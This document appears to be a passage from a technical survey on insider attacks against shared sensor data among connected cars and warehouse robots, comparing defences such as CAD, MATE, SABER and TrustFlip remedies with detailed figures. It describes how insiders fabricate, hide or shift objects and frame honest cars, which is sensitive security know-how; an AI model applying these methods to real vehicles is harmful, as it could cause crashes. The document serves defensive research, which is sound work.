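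| Data shared | Fabricated object | Removed object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The criterion for fabrication is generous, since any overlap between a detected box and the target area counts as a success.

The last row follows from how receivers combine object lists. They accept any object that at least one car lists, so an insider can easily add a false object but can't remove a real one that an honest car has reported. When cars share raw points or feature maps instead, the receiver merges the data before it looks for objects, so the insider's data can corrupt the evidence from honest cars.

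The researchers also drove three cars with lidar, satellite positioning and radios around Mcity, a test track in Michigan, and recorded eight scenarios. They ran the attacks offline on these recordings, using the Baidu Apollo driving software. In one scenario, the victim was turning right at a green light. An attacker sharing raw points made a crossing vehicle appear in 76 per cent of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the car. In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking place as a vehicle approached from behind. The attacker hid that vehicle for the first 45 frames, and it reappeared in the last five, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision.

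### Maps of free, occupied and unseen space

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), in which cars also exchange simple maps of the road. It works as follows:

1. Each car discards lidar points that lie off the road or on the ground, and groups the rest into objects.
2. It marks the outline of each object as occupied. In every direction, it marks the road as free up to the nearest object. Everything else is unknown, including whatever lies behind an object or more than about 50 metres away.
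3. It estimates how each object is moving and broadcasts the map, which takes up about 10 kilobytes. A receiver uses the movements to shift all the maps to the same moment.
4. The receiver looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It merges the maps and treats disputed places as unknown, unless its own map covers them, in which case it trusts its own.
5. It compares the merged map with the objects that shared perception has detected. A detected object in free space may be fabricated, and an occupied patch with no detected object may conceal a removed one.

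The last step is necessary because an insider can also falsify its map. Suppose it fabricates a stopped vehicle beyond the bend but marks the lane as free in its own map, so that the maps agree with one another. To have any effect, the false vehicle must appear in the receiver's detections, where it conflicts with the free space reported by an honest oncoming car. This conflict does not arise if no honest car can see the lane.

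This requirement is easy to meet in the test data. The honest cars' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim, and all the targets were within that distance. A quiet road would have much poorer coverage.

CAD's headline detection rate was 91.5 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. For individual attacks, it detected 81 to 84 per cent, with false-positive rates between 2.0 and 5.6 per cent. These lower detection figures are the safer guide to the simulated attacks. False-positive rates rose to about 14 per cent for pedestrians, because a small error in a map matters more when the object is small.

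Much of this performance came from the receiver's own lidar. For fabricated vehicles, CAD correctly flagged 80 to 85 per cent of all false detections, including errors not caused by an attack, and 70 to 78 per cent when it used only the receiver's own map. Exchanging maps therefore added 7 to 10 percentage points in these scenes. The exchange matters more where the receiver cannot see. In the right-turn recording, the false vehicle was in the victim's blind spot, and another car's map exposed it when it was 15 metres away. In the parking recording, however, the victim's own map revealed the hidden vehicle 2.1 seconds before the potential collision.

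Zhang and colleagues also tested an older defence that checks each point cloud separately for beams that pass through solid surfaces. It caught 78 per cent of the raw-point attacks at a false-positive rate of 3.9 per cent. When the attacker avoided such beams, more than 70 per cent of the attacks still succeeded, and the test did little better than guessing at detecting them. CAD is harder to evade in this way because it compares the false object with evidence the attacker did not produce.

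CAD identifies a disputed place but not necessarily a dishonest sender. For that, the receiver still needs an honest majority.

### Deciding which senders to include

Several other defences assess each sender's contribution as a whole and leave it out or give it less weight if it looks suspicious. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three of these defences, ROBOSAC, MADE and LUCIA. They reran ROBOSAC and LUCIA on the same set of attacks.

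In ROBOSAC, the receiver picks some of the other cars at random, combines their data, and checks whether the detected objects agree well enough with those it detects with only its own sensors. If they do, it accepts the group, and otherwise it tries another. After a fixed number of failures, it relies on its own sensors. In the rerun with five cars, the receiver drew three of the other four and had nine attempts. If one of the four is an attacker, a random draw excludes it a quarter of the time, so nine independent draws would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one group without the attacker.

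The receiver also has to recognise an honest group when it draws one, and a single false object makes this difficult. If the receiver alone sees ten objects and an honest group shows it six more that were hidden, 10 of 16 objects match. If a group containing an insider adds only one fabricated vehicle, 10 of 11 match. The dishonest group agrees better with the receiver, so a stricter threshold would reject the most useful senders first.

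MADE compares the receiver's solo detections with those it makes using one sender's data. To decide whether the difference is suspicious, it computes a conformal p-value, roughly the share of known honest cases that were at least as inconsistent. If 5 honest cases in 1,000 differed that much, the p-value is about 0.005. Each sender tested adds another chance of a false alarm, so MADE also corrects for the number of tests. The p-values are reliable only if the known cases resemble current traffic. A car with a better view could look inconsistent because it reveals many objects hidden from the receiver.

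LUCIA measures how far each sender's feature map disagrees with the others and, when combining the maps, gives less weight to senders that disagree more. This reduces a suspect's influence without having to decide whether it is honest. But LUCIA averages the disagreement over the whole map, so a change limited to a few square metres barely affects the score. In the rerun, it flagged 91 per cent of attackers that altered the entire map to remove one object, and 3 per cent of honest cars. Against the localised fabrication attack of Zhang and colleagues, it flagged 27 per cent of both attackers and honest cars, so its flags did not distinguish between them.

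### Trust in senders and in objects

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system that gives a separate trust score to each sender and each reported object. Cars and roadside sensors send a central computer their object lists and an estimate of the area each can see. Buildings and other vehicles limit that area, so the system recalculates it for every frame. Without this estimate, the computer would penalise an honest car for missing an object behind a lorry.

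MATE represents each score by a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α for evidence in favour and β for evidence against, and its mean is

trust = α / (α + β)

When a sender reports an object, the object's α increases by the sender's trust score, and when a sender should have seen the object but doesn't report it, β increases instead. A sender's own trust score then rises when it reports trusted objects and falls when it reports doubtful ones or misses trusted ones. Evidence gradually loses weight as it ages, so past honest reports don't keep a sender's score high indefinitely.

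Suppose an insider reports a stopped vehicle, and two honest cars with a clear view of the spot report nothing there. Each of the three cars has a trust score of 0.8, and the reported vehicle starts with α = β = 1. If the cars' scores stay fixed, α is 9 and β is 17 after ten frames, so trust in the reported vehicle is 0.35. MATE can also give negative evidence more weight. With triple weight, β is 49 and trust falls to 0.16.

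Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE on simulated city junctions, each observed by four cars or roadside sensors. They measured the error in the combined picture of traffic, counting wrong positions, missing objects and false objects. MATE removed 94 per cent of the error the attack caused when one source fabricated stationary objects, and 76 per cent when two of the four sources fabricated moving objects.

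The rule that five sources are needed to outvote two liars assumes that the liars support each other. In the second result, the attackers apparently invented their objects separately, so each false object had only one supporter and the rule did not apply. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers would be harder to identify unless some of the honest sources already had high trust. They also note that the model is ineffective when few sources overlap.

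In a third test, an insider concealed two real objects. The combined picture hardly changed because other sources still detected them, but MATE lowered its trust in the insider. That could help if the same car later became the only one with a view of an object.

### How true reports hide one lie

An insider that lies about everything soon loses trust. A more careful one might report 19 objects correctly and lie only about the one that will make the victim brake. Over 50 frames, it sends 1,000 reports, of which 950 are true and 50 false. If its trust score starts with α = β = 1 and every report counts equally, the result is

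(1 + 950) / (2 + 1,000) ≈ 0.95

If the receiver keeps a separate score for the sender's reports about the false object, it gets

1 / (2 + 50) ≈ 0.02

Liu and colleagues call this problem evidence dilution. Collecting more frames does not solve it, because true reports accumulate 19 times as fast as false ones, so the pooled score is still 0.95 after 500 frames.

Heavier penalties don't solve the problem either. If each false report counts nine times, the lying car's pooled score falls to 0.68. But an honest car that makes the same number of mistakes, spread at random over all 20 objects, also gets 0.68, so no threshold on the pooled score can separate the two. With a separate score for each object, the honest car averages about 0.93 per object, while the lying car gets 0.02 for one of them. In an experiment with MATE on object lists, quadrupling the penalty raised the detection rate for fabricated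 objects from 11 to 36 per cent, but also raised the false-positive rate from 10 to 32 per cent.

Separate scores also have a drawback, because an honest car can also be wrong about one object for many frames, perhaps because a post blocks part of its view. Liu and colleagues therefore propose SABER, which keeps MATE's general scores and adds separate ones only for suspicious pairs of sender and object.

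It finds these pairs with the cumulative-sum test, which here counts repeated omissions and unsupported reports. The test considers only objects close to at least one car, since distant objects cause many honest errors. A pair that fails the test is not yet guilty. SABER first estimates from the other senders' reports how likely it is that the object exists. Let q be that probability. The consistency of the suspect's claim is q if it reports the object and 1 − q if it omits it. The weight of the evidence is proportional to

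|2q − 1|

If the others are 90 per cent sure that a vehicle is there and the suspect omits it, the consistency is 0.1 and the weight is 0.8 times a fixed multiplier. If the others are undecided, q is 0.5 and the weight is zero.

The calculation of q excludes the suspect's own reports, past and present, so the suspect can't corroborate an object it made up. When a pair first fails the test, SABER also uses the contradictions it recorded during screening, which speeds up its response. A sender's final trust score can't exceed the lowest score among its suspicious pairs, however many true reports it sends about other objects. This limit ends if the sender's reports about the disputed object consistently agree with the other senders' reports again.

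Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 simulated cases with three to five cars. After ten honest frames, one car attacked for the next ten. For attacks on a single object, the table gives the share of attackers flagged, then the share of honest cars flagged. The feature-map attacks use Zhang and colleagues' method.

| Attack | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from object list | – | – | 97.2% / 14.5% | 90.3% / 3.5% |
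| Fabricated in object list | – | – | 11.4% / 10.1% | 100% / 5.6% |
| Removed from feature map | 3.9% / 3.5% | 30.0% / 27.7% | 94.7% / 26.0% | 85.9% / 1.3% |
| Fabricated in feature map | 1.9% / 1.9% | 27.1% / 27.4% | 34.3% / 20.7% | 87.6% / 1.4% |

MATE caught slightly more removals than SABER, but it wrongly flagged many more honest cars. Its poor results against fabrication don't necessarily contradict its success at the simulated junctions, because the two studies measured different things. Hallyburton and Pajic measured the accuracy of the combined traffic picture, which can improve when the system doubts a false object. Liu and colleagues checked whether the sender's score fell below a fixed threshold. They developed SABER and chose the threshold themselves, so an independent test would be useful. SABER's advantage doesn't depend only on the threshold, however. For fabricated objects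 in object lists, a measure of how well the scores separate attackers from honest cars was 0.96 for SABER and 0.53 for MATE, where 0.5 means no separation.

SABER corrected other weaknesses besides dilution. When the researchers replaced its separate scores with one pooled score per sender, detection in object lists fell from 90 to 69 per cent for removals and from 100 to 75 per cent for fabrications. When they let the suspect's reports count towards q, detection fell to 6 per cent for removals and zero for fabrications. Both tests kept the original threshold, which exaggerates some of the loss. After the researchers adjusted the threshold to restore detection to at least 90 per cent, each variant still flagged more honest cars than the full system did.

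SABER also misses most brief fabrications. When an attacker added a fabricated object to its object list for five frames, about half a second, SABER flagged it in 1 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for seven frames and 100 per cent for ten. An attacker could also switch from one object to another before any single score fell far enough to trigger a flag. If one sender in 10,000 were an attacker, a false-positive rate of 5.6 per cent would mean that only about one flag in 560 was correct.

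### Observations that an insider withholds

MATE and SABER penalise a car for omitting an object only if the car should have been able to see it. Both rely on the car to send an estimate of the area it can see. An insider that wants to hide a pedestrian can claim that the pedestrian is outside its view, and the omission then counts as missing information.

Liu and colleagues exclude this behaviour from their threat model because the car withholds an observation rather than supplying a false one. The distinction makes sense when other cars can see the pedestrian, since the receiver loses only a duplicate report. But if the insider has the only clear view, the receiver misses the pedestrian just as it would after a false report. The receiver is still no worse off than if the insider's car had been absent. A system that penalised every omission would also penalise honest cars with dirty or damaged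 sensors.

A receiver could partly check the claim by working out what the car should see. Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Beyond Line of Sight*. They place each car at its estimated position, add the objects it reports, and calculate which parts of the road remain visible. If a car claims to see an object outside that area, either its position or the object's must be wrong. The same calculation could expose a car that claims not to see an unobstructed place nearby, but it couldn't distinguish a lying car from one with a failed sensor.

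### Honest errors that look like lies

Even without an attacker, cars can send conflicting reports that make a receiver list vehicles that do not exist. A car reports each object's position relative to itself, and the receiver adds this to the car's own satellite position. If the satellite position is wrong by 3 metres, so is the position of every object the car reports. When several cars report the same lorry, the receiver has to match their reports to one object. If the reported positions are too far apart, it lists two lorries instead of one.

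Mohammadisarab and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated highway where half the vehicles were connected. Within 50 metres, a car's own sensors correctly located 71 per cent of the other vehicles, because traffic blocked its view of the rest. Error-free shared data raised this to 98 per cent. When errors in satellite positions had a standard deviation of 2 metres, cars detected about one vehicle too many in each 50-metre distance band, or about ten ghost vehicles over the full 500 metres. Very noisy sensors raised the excess to about four per band.

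The assumed position error strongly affects how often honest cars appear to disagree. Suppose two honest cars measure a lorry perfectly relative to themselves, but each has a satellite positioning error with a standard deviation of 2 metres both along and across the road. They will place the lorry more than 5 metres apart about 21 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, which Antonopoulos and colleagues consider typical of standard satellite positioning, this would practically never happen. When Zhang and colleagues tested CAD with position errors of at most 0.2 metres, the share of false detections it caught fell by 3.1 percentage points, but this is little evidence of how it would perform with errors ten times as large.

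Persistent errors could be a particular problem for SABER because its screening relies on honest errors being brief. Liu and colleagues found that this was mostly true of simulated lidar detections. But near tall buildings, a satellite receiver's position estimate can be off in the same direction for many seconds. The car would then repeatedly report objects where others see none and miss objects that others see, so it would look like an insider that was both fabricating and removing vehicles.

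One response is to keep the uncertainty in the result. Antonopoulos and colleagues divide the road into small cells and estimate the probability that each is occupied. Every cell starts at 0.5, and each car that can see it updates the probability by Bayes' rule. Suppose each car correctly reports 90 per cent of occupied cells and wrongly reports 10 per cent of free cells as occupied. One "occupied" report raises a cell's probability to 0.90, and a second raises it to 0.99. If a third car reports the cell as free, the probability returns to 0.90. One report each way leaves it at 0.5, the same as for a cell that no car has seen.

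The calculation gives the same result whether the conflicting report comes from an insider or from a car that failed to detect a vehicle. To help tell the cases apart, Antonopoulos and colleagues count the cells on which two cars disagree and check whether one car contradicts several others. In a simulated roundabout with nominal position errors, sharing data among six cars raised the fraction of occupied cells that the system found from 0.82 to 0.94.

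The update also assumes that the cars' errors are independent. If a second car only repeats the first car's observation, the probability should stay at 0.90, but the formula still raises it to 0.99. Mohammadisarab and colleagues combine positions with a more cautious method, covariance intersection, which does not assume independence. If two position estimates each have a variance of 4 square metres, averaging them as independent estimates would reduce the variance to 2, while covariance intersection leaves it at 4. A repeated report therefore adds no false confidence, but agreement between two independent observations does not reduce the variance either.

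## Attacks that exploit the cross-check itself

When cars share sensor data, most defences assume that a car that disagrees with the others is probably sending false data on purpose. But attackers are rare, so a disagreement may well be an honest error, and defences such as MATE and SABER therefore look for disagreements that persist.

An attacker who knows how the cross-check works can make an honest car disagree persistently with the others, or keep its own lies too small to count as disagreement. With enough accomplices, it can outnumber the honest cars. It can also report an honest car to the misbehaviour authority.

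### Framing an honest car

Liu, Wang and two colleagues, who later developed SABER, describe an attack called TrustFlip in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026). The attacker places a physical object near the road that lidar software detects from some directions but not from others. Suppose such an object stands beyond the bend. An honest car approaching from behind reports nothing there, while two honest cars that see it from the side report a vehicle. All three reported what their software found, but the first car disagrees with the majority, so the defence trusts it less or drops its data. If only that car can see another vehicle further along the road, the others then fail to detect that vehicle.

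The attacker controls no car, sends no messages and needs no credential, so it is not an insider. To design the object, it needs a copy of the perception software and must know the defence and its thresholds. On the road, it needs to know only the layout and the cars' approximate positions.

The researchers added objects of three designs to 430 simulated scenarios with two to five cars, and to recordings of real traffic. They counted an attack as successful if MATE lowered the victim's trust score below a threshold after ten frames, if LUCIA cut the victim's contribution to under 10 per cent, or if MADE flagged the victim. For an attack on CAD to succeed, CAD only had to report a conflict where the object stood. The table gives the highest success rates in simulation, and its last column adds a remedy the researchers propose.

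| Defence | No attack | TrustFlip | TrustFlip with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| LUCIA | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| CAD | – | 50.8% | 0.5% |

The headline figure of 87.76 per cent is for MATE, which distrusted the honest victim in 12.9 per cent of scenarios even when nobody had placed an object. Noisier data raise this baseline rate. On recordings of real traffic, it was 27.8 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent under attack.

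The attack also reduced average precision, a score out of 100 based on how many real objects the cars find and how many of their detections are right. The largest loss, 6.0 points, occurred with LUCIA in a test where the attack raised the share of suppressed victims only from 31.7 to 32.9 per cent. In the test that produced the 87.76 per cent figure, the loss was 4.2 points. The two headline figures therefore come from different systems, and wrongful blame can't easily explain the larger loss.

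Without any attack, excluding the victim from every frame lowered the average score by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the perception software. Such averages can hide the danger, because a vehicle about to cross the receiver's path counts no more than one parked far away.

The researchers built full-size prototypes of two designs and scanned them on a closed road with everything stationary. The software missed both prototypes from behind but detected both from the side. The researchers built the design that produced the 87.76 per cent figure only as a 1:35 model. The physical tests covered only sensing, so the evidence for wrongful blame comes from simulated and modified data.

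### Sensitivity and correct blame

ROBOSAC rarely excluded the victim, because a disagreement over one object hardly changes how well two scenes match. For the same reason, it is poor at catching an insider who lies about one object. LUCIA showed the same trade-off when the researchers made it average over larger areas. TrustFlip then succeeded less often, but LUCIA lost the fine detail it needs to detect a local lie.

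Liu and colleagues call this the sensitivity–attribution dilemma. A defence that reacts to small conflicts catches more lies, but it also gives an attacker more ways to frame honest cars. A defence that resists TrustFlip may just have failed to notice the conflict.

SABER may be especially exposed to TrustFlip. A TrustFlip object can make an honest car persistently contradict the others about one nearby object, which is the pattern Liu and colleagues designed SABER to catch. Leaving out the suspected car's own reports doesn't help, because the other cars really do detect something.

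With the proposed remedy, TrustReflect, a car marks a place as uncertain when its view of that place has conflicted with the majority's for two frames in a row. The defence then stops using that place to judge trust. This reduced TrustFlip's success rate by 35 to 100 per cent. For MATE, however, the remaining 28.6 per cent is three times the 9.5 per cent that occurs with the remedy and no attack.

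TrustReflect also depends on the suspect's honesty. An insider can mark the place it is lying about as uncertain to avoid losing trust. Its data about that place are then excluded too, so it cannot add a fabricated object there. But it can still withhold a real object that only it can see, just as it can by misstating its field of view. The researchers exclude such masking from their threat model and leave open how to tell it from honest doubt.

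### Lies that fit what the receiver knows

An insider can also avoid disagreement by lying only where the receiver has little evidence of its own. In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the most useful messages describe places the receiver cannot see, and so are the hardest for it to verify. Their attack lies about those places and agrees with the receiver elsewhere. It passed ROBOSAC and another consensus check in nearly 100 per cent of cases, without access to the victim's model. They also propose a defence that checks whether objects appear, move and disappear plausibly over time, and report that it detects over 90 per cent of such attacks.

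Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, doubt that false reports about blind spots do much harm, because blind spots are usually far from the victim. In their example, the nearest false detection was more than 20 metres away. The objection is fair when the blind spot is several lanes away, but at the bend the blind spot is the lane ahead.

In their own attack, one insider alters its shared feature maps so that a real vehicle in plain view appears up to half a metre from its true position in each frame. The shifted vehicle still overlaps the real one, so the conflict covers only a small area, which CAD tolerates. But the victim's software tracks vehicles and predicts their paths. Repeated shifts in one direction produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which grew to 3 to 5 metres in the predicted path. A car in the next lane then seems to be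 cutting in, and the victim brakes. Shifting a vehicle the other way can make a blocked lane look clear.

In simulated scenarios, the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim in 19 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the perception model and on what the attacker knew about the victim's prediction software. On recordings of real traffic, the figure was only 7 to 11 per cent. In both tests, the victim followed a fixed path and could not react, so the researchers also ran simulations in which it could:

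| Effect of the shift | Runs affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring car seems to enter the lane | 9 of 12 | Needless braking |
| Stopped vehicle seems to leave the lane | 4 of 10 | Late braking |

The first attack slowed the victim by an average of 11.7 km/h. In the worst run of the second attack, the victim came within a tenth of a second of a collision. With so few runs, the true success rates could range from about 43 to 95 per cent for the first attack and 12 to 74 per cent for the second.

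At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, CAD detected 5 to 13 per cent of the half-metre attacks, and LUCIA and MADE each detected less than 9 per cent. Random alarms at the same rate would detect 5 per cent. The attack changes less than 0.04 per cent of the feature map, which is too little for LUCIA or MADE to detect reliably.

The proposed defence, PoseGuard, compares the cars' data only around vehicles that could affect the victim's next move. It detected 58 to 84 per cent of the attacks in simulation and about half of those on the real recordings. If the false-positive rate applies to each frame, ten checks a second would produce a false alarm about every two seconds.

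PoseGuard mainly detects unusually strong false data, so an insider can avoid most detection by keeping the data's strength normal and accepting a lower success rate. PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 per cent of these weaker attacks in single-frame tests. They still moved the vehicle roughly where the insider wanted in 42 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 75 to 94 per cent for the full attack.

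### An insider that adapts, and several that agree

Exchanging more data strengthens cross-checks, but the insider receives the data too. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a single insider that uses the maps cars exchange for CAD to predict where no honest car will have a clear view. CAD's success rate against fabricated objects fell from 83.5 per cent for an earlier attack to 32.0 per cent for this one. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 62%" is this drop in relative terms. For removed objects, the rate fell only from 90.1 to 78.2 per cent, because the insider can't choose where a real object is.

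The adaptive attack did little or no better than the earlier one against three defences that do not exchange maps. But those defences stopped fewer than a fifth of the fabrications from either attack, so CAD still protected a receiver better.

Time and distance also limit the insider. When it continued the fabrication for three more frames, CAD's success rate recovered to 63.2 per cent. In another test, the rate was 40.2 per cent when the insider had to place the object within a 15-metre zone and 14.8 per cent with a 50-metre zone. The larger zone gives the insider more places to avoid detection, but many of them are too far from the victim to matter.

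He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, tested between one and four insiders in simulated scenes with two to seven cars. The insiders used an earlier version of the blind-spot attack that Lin and colleagues extended. Average precision was 91 without an attack. Under attack, it was:

| Insiders | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 49 | 85 | 82 |
| 2 | 22 | 75 | 25 | 79 |
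| 3 | 17 | 66 | 13 | 67 |
| 4 | 9 | 50 | 11 | 67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one insider but almost useless against two. It gives more trust to senders whose data resemble the others', and the two insiders sent similar data. Their average trust score was 0.62, compared with 0.68 for honest cars. The insiders used the same method but prepared their false data independently. Insiders who coordinate could do more damage.

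GLST, He and colleagues' defence, also compares small regions that matter for detection and checks how closely each sender's data match the receiver's own. If four of the seven cars in a scene are insiders, a majority vote would fail, but GLST can still work because it treats the receiver's data as trustworthy. However, those data are least useful for judging what happens round a bend.

ROBOSAC oddly improves from 49 to 75 when a second insider joins. The cause may be a different mix of scenes, since scenes with only two cars cannot include a second insider. This oddity is a reason not to read much into small differences in the table.

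Extra insiders added less to the half-metre attack. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the detected vehicle and the false position on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.53 with one insider, 0.62 with two and 0.64 with three.

### False accusations

An insider can also frame an honest car by sending the misbehaviour authority a false complaint, much as compromised sensors can falsely accuse a storage node. In a system such as MATE, the insider doesn't need to file a formal complaint, because each object it reports can count against cars that should have seen the object but did not report it.

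Suppose the authority revokes a car's certificates after k complaints from different identities. As with endorsements, k must exceed the number of dishonest identities. Two insiders with three pseudonyms each can file six complaints, so k must be at least seven. But a liar on a quiet road may never meet seven honest witnesses, and so may keep its certificates. If k is too low, the insiders can remove honest cars one after another, and each removal leaves fewer honest cars to report them.

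One protection is to require evidence. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes a US design in which a complaint will include the suspicious messages, their certificates, and the accuser's certificate and signature. The authority investigates before it revokes anything. The suspect's signatures prevent the accuser from making up messages, and some messages are conclusive, such as two that put the same car in places a kilometre apart at the same instant.

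An agent's failure to respond is harder to document. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) considers a car that ignores requests to coordinate a manoeuvre. It suggests providing proof that the car could transmit, such as a manoeuvre request the car had approved.

A signed warning about a stopped vehicle proves only which car sent it. The claim that the lane was empty is still supported only by the accuser's report. TrustFlip could lead several honest cars to file complaints with genuine evidence against an innocent car. None of the defences in the TrustFlip tests removes a car permanently, so the results do not show what an authority would do with such complaints.

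The authority could also limit how many complaints each car can file. If ten insiders can file six complaints each and it takes three to revoke a car, they can remove at most 20 honest cars. The authority would have to link each car's pseudonyms to enforce the limit, and a taxi that meets many faulty cars might use up its allowance.

Another option is to fine cars that send false information instead of revoking their credentials. Ruj, Cavenaghi and colleagues (2011) propose this in *Data-centric Misbehavior Detection in VANETs* because they expect most drivers to lie for selfish reasons, such as gaining access to a lane. An authority could fine false accusers too, although a fine would hardly deter someone who wants to cause a crash.

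Penalties must also allow for honest mistakes. If a fine follows three false complaints, an insider that always lies will incur it after three complaints, while an honest car that is right 95 per cent of the time will incur it after 60 on average. But the authority first needs another independent source to determine which complaints were false.

### Noticing a conflict, naming the liar and acting safely

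A defence's "success rate" can refer to different achievements. In the TrustFlip tests, CAD's figure counts conflicts it noticed, while MATE's counts honest cars it distrusted. Neither measures whether a car would have driven safely. The three outcomes need different evidence, and their mistakes have different costs:

| Outcome | What it requires | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a conflict | One honest source with a view of the place | A missed lie or needless caution |
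| Naming the liar | An honest majority or a source the receiver already trusts | Exclusion of an honest car |
| Acting safely | Enough time and distance to handle either possibility | A crash or a delay |

A system can flag the wrong car as untrustworthy with little immediate effect. In an idealised test, Liu and colleagues deleted one object from the victim's reports. MATE then flagged the victim in 98.3 per cent of scenarios, but average precision fell only from 87.1 to 84.5.

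Detecting an attack doesn't guarantee a safe response either. PoseGuard detected the half-metre attack in all 22 runs where the victim could react, but an alarm does not give the other vehicle's true position. In those runs, the victim could rely on its own sensors because the other vehicle was in view. It could not do so if the bend hid the other vehicle.

Ruj and colleagues argue that detecting false information matters more than identifying its sender. This is true for a driver who receives conflicting reports about a bend ahead and can slow down without knowing who lied. The authority can take longer and demand stronger evidence before it revokes the sender's certificate, but until it does, the sender can issue another false warning at the next bend.

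## Experiments with teams of robots and of language-model agents

In a warehouse, one computer plans every robot's route, so the operator can send one robot past another at a set time to check its report. A driver on a quiet road cannot arrange for a second car to check a warning before acting on it. Robots can also measure one another's radio signals, or pay a deposit that they lose if their reports conflict with the rest. Researchers have tried these ideas in simulation, and some of them on real robots. Similar problems arise in teams of language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to divide up a task and exchange messages about it. These agents are harder to check because the others on the team often see only what they write.

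### Robots scheduled to see one another

Warehouse robots report their positions to a central planner. A compromised robot can leave its assigned route and enter a forbidden area where people are working, while still reporting positions along that route. *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks* (Wardega, Tron and Li, 2019) proposes using the other robots' cameras to catch it. The planner chooses routes on which robots pass close to one another at known times, and each robot reports which others it saw. The plan is secure if no robot can reach the forbidden area without missing a planned sighting or causing an unplanned one.

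This depends on how far a robot can travel between sightings. Suppose other robots see it at point A at time t₁ and at point B at time t₂, and its top speed is v. It can visit a point X in between only if

distance(A, X) + distance(X, B) ≤ v(t₂ − t₁)

If a robot is seen at point A and later at point B, it can only have visited places whose distances from A and B add up to no more than it could travel between the sightings. These places fill an ellipse with A and B as its foci. Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, plan routes so that no such ellipse touches a forbidden area. In their tests, robots move at most 0.5 metres per time step. If two sightings are 10 steps apart, a robot can cover 5 metres between them, so it cannot visit a place 2 metres from A and 3.5 metres from B. If the sightings are 12 steps apart, it can cover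 6 metres, which is enough for the 5.5-metre trip through that place.

Routes planned without regard to security rarely meet this condition. Wardega, Tron and Li generated random grids on which robots move one square at a time and see only robots in adjacent squares. On 8-by-8 grids with three to ten robots, between 89 and 98 per cent of ordinary plans let a compromised robot reach a forbidden square unnoticed. On grids with obstacles, which were up to 80 squares wide, 94 to 100 per cent of plans did. The attacker knew every robot's route but controlled only one robot.

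Finding a secure plan is much harder than finding an ordinary one, because the planner has to rule out every possible detour by every robot. With a limit of two hours for this step, the results for 50 grids of each kind were:

| Grid | Robots | Already secure | Secured by new routes | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 31 |
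| 10 × 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 43 |

### What the sightings cost

Wardega, Tron and Li gave the robots five more time steps to reach their goals than the ordinary plan allowed, which limits the delay to five steps. They left measuring the extra distance to future work. The layout clearly matters. In an example from Boston University's *Modeling physical masquerade attacks* (2025), a plan for two robots is secure if they meet once, halfway along their routes. But Wardega, Tron and Li found that robots with goals in different rooms must travel together for significant distances.

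Yang and Tron had three robots map a 10 by 10 metre area containing two forbidden zones. With the security rules added, the robots left the top left corner unexplored. Even then, the planner could find a secure solution only after the researchers added a fixed checkpoint, such as a security camera, for one robot to visit.

The researchers then kept the three original routes and added robots to observe them. The planner found no solution with one or two extra robots, but found one with three, so restoring the lost coverage while keeping the team secure required doubling its size. Three extra robots would also have been enough to give each original robot a permanent companion, but an attacker who took over both members of a pair could then avoid detection. The planner therefore gives priority to sightings between robots from different groups.

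### Keeping the attacker short of information

A compromised robot can plan a detour that nobody will see only if it knows where the other robots will be. *HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) limits this knowledge by having the planner announce only a few steps of the plan at a time. Before each announcement, the planner checks whether any robot could use the information to be certain of an undetected detour. If so, it announces fewer steps. The ordinary routes do not change, so the robots do not travel further.

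The method provably deters an attacker that acts only when it is sure of escaping detection. It also covers several compromised robots if they do not know about one another and cannot coordinate. For 100 robots, checking the announcements took about two minutes on average and at most six minutes.

An attacker may also take a chance. Wardega and colleagues simulated such "bold" attackers on 32-by-32 grids with 10 to 100 robots. When the planner relied on the robots' reports of their own positions and announced the whole plan, it missed essentially every intrusion. With sightings and limited announcements, it missed 22 per cent when there were 100 robots, and more when there were fewer. The researchers also varied the two measures separately:

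| Steps announced | Missed without sightings | Missed with sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | About 94% | About 64% |

Most of the remaining risk comes from long periods when a robot goes unseen. Bold attackers reached the forbidden square in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts when no robot went unseen for more than about 15 steps, but in about 70 per cent when the longest gap was 40 steps. A robot that starts near the forbidden square and far from the others is certain to succeed. Crowded warehouses are safer than quiet ones because the robots see each other more often.

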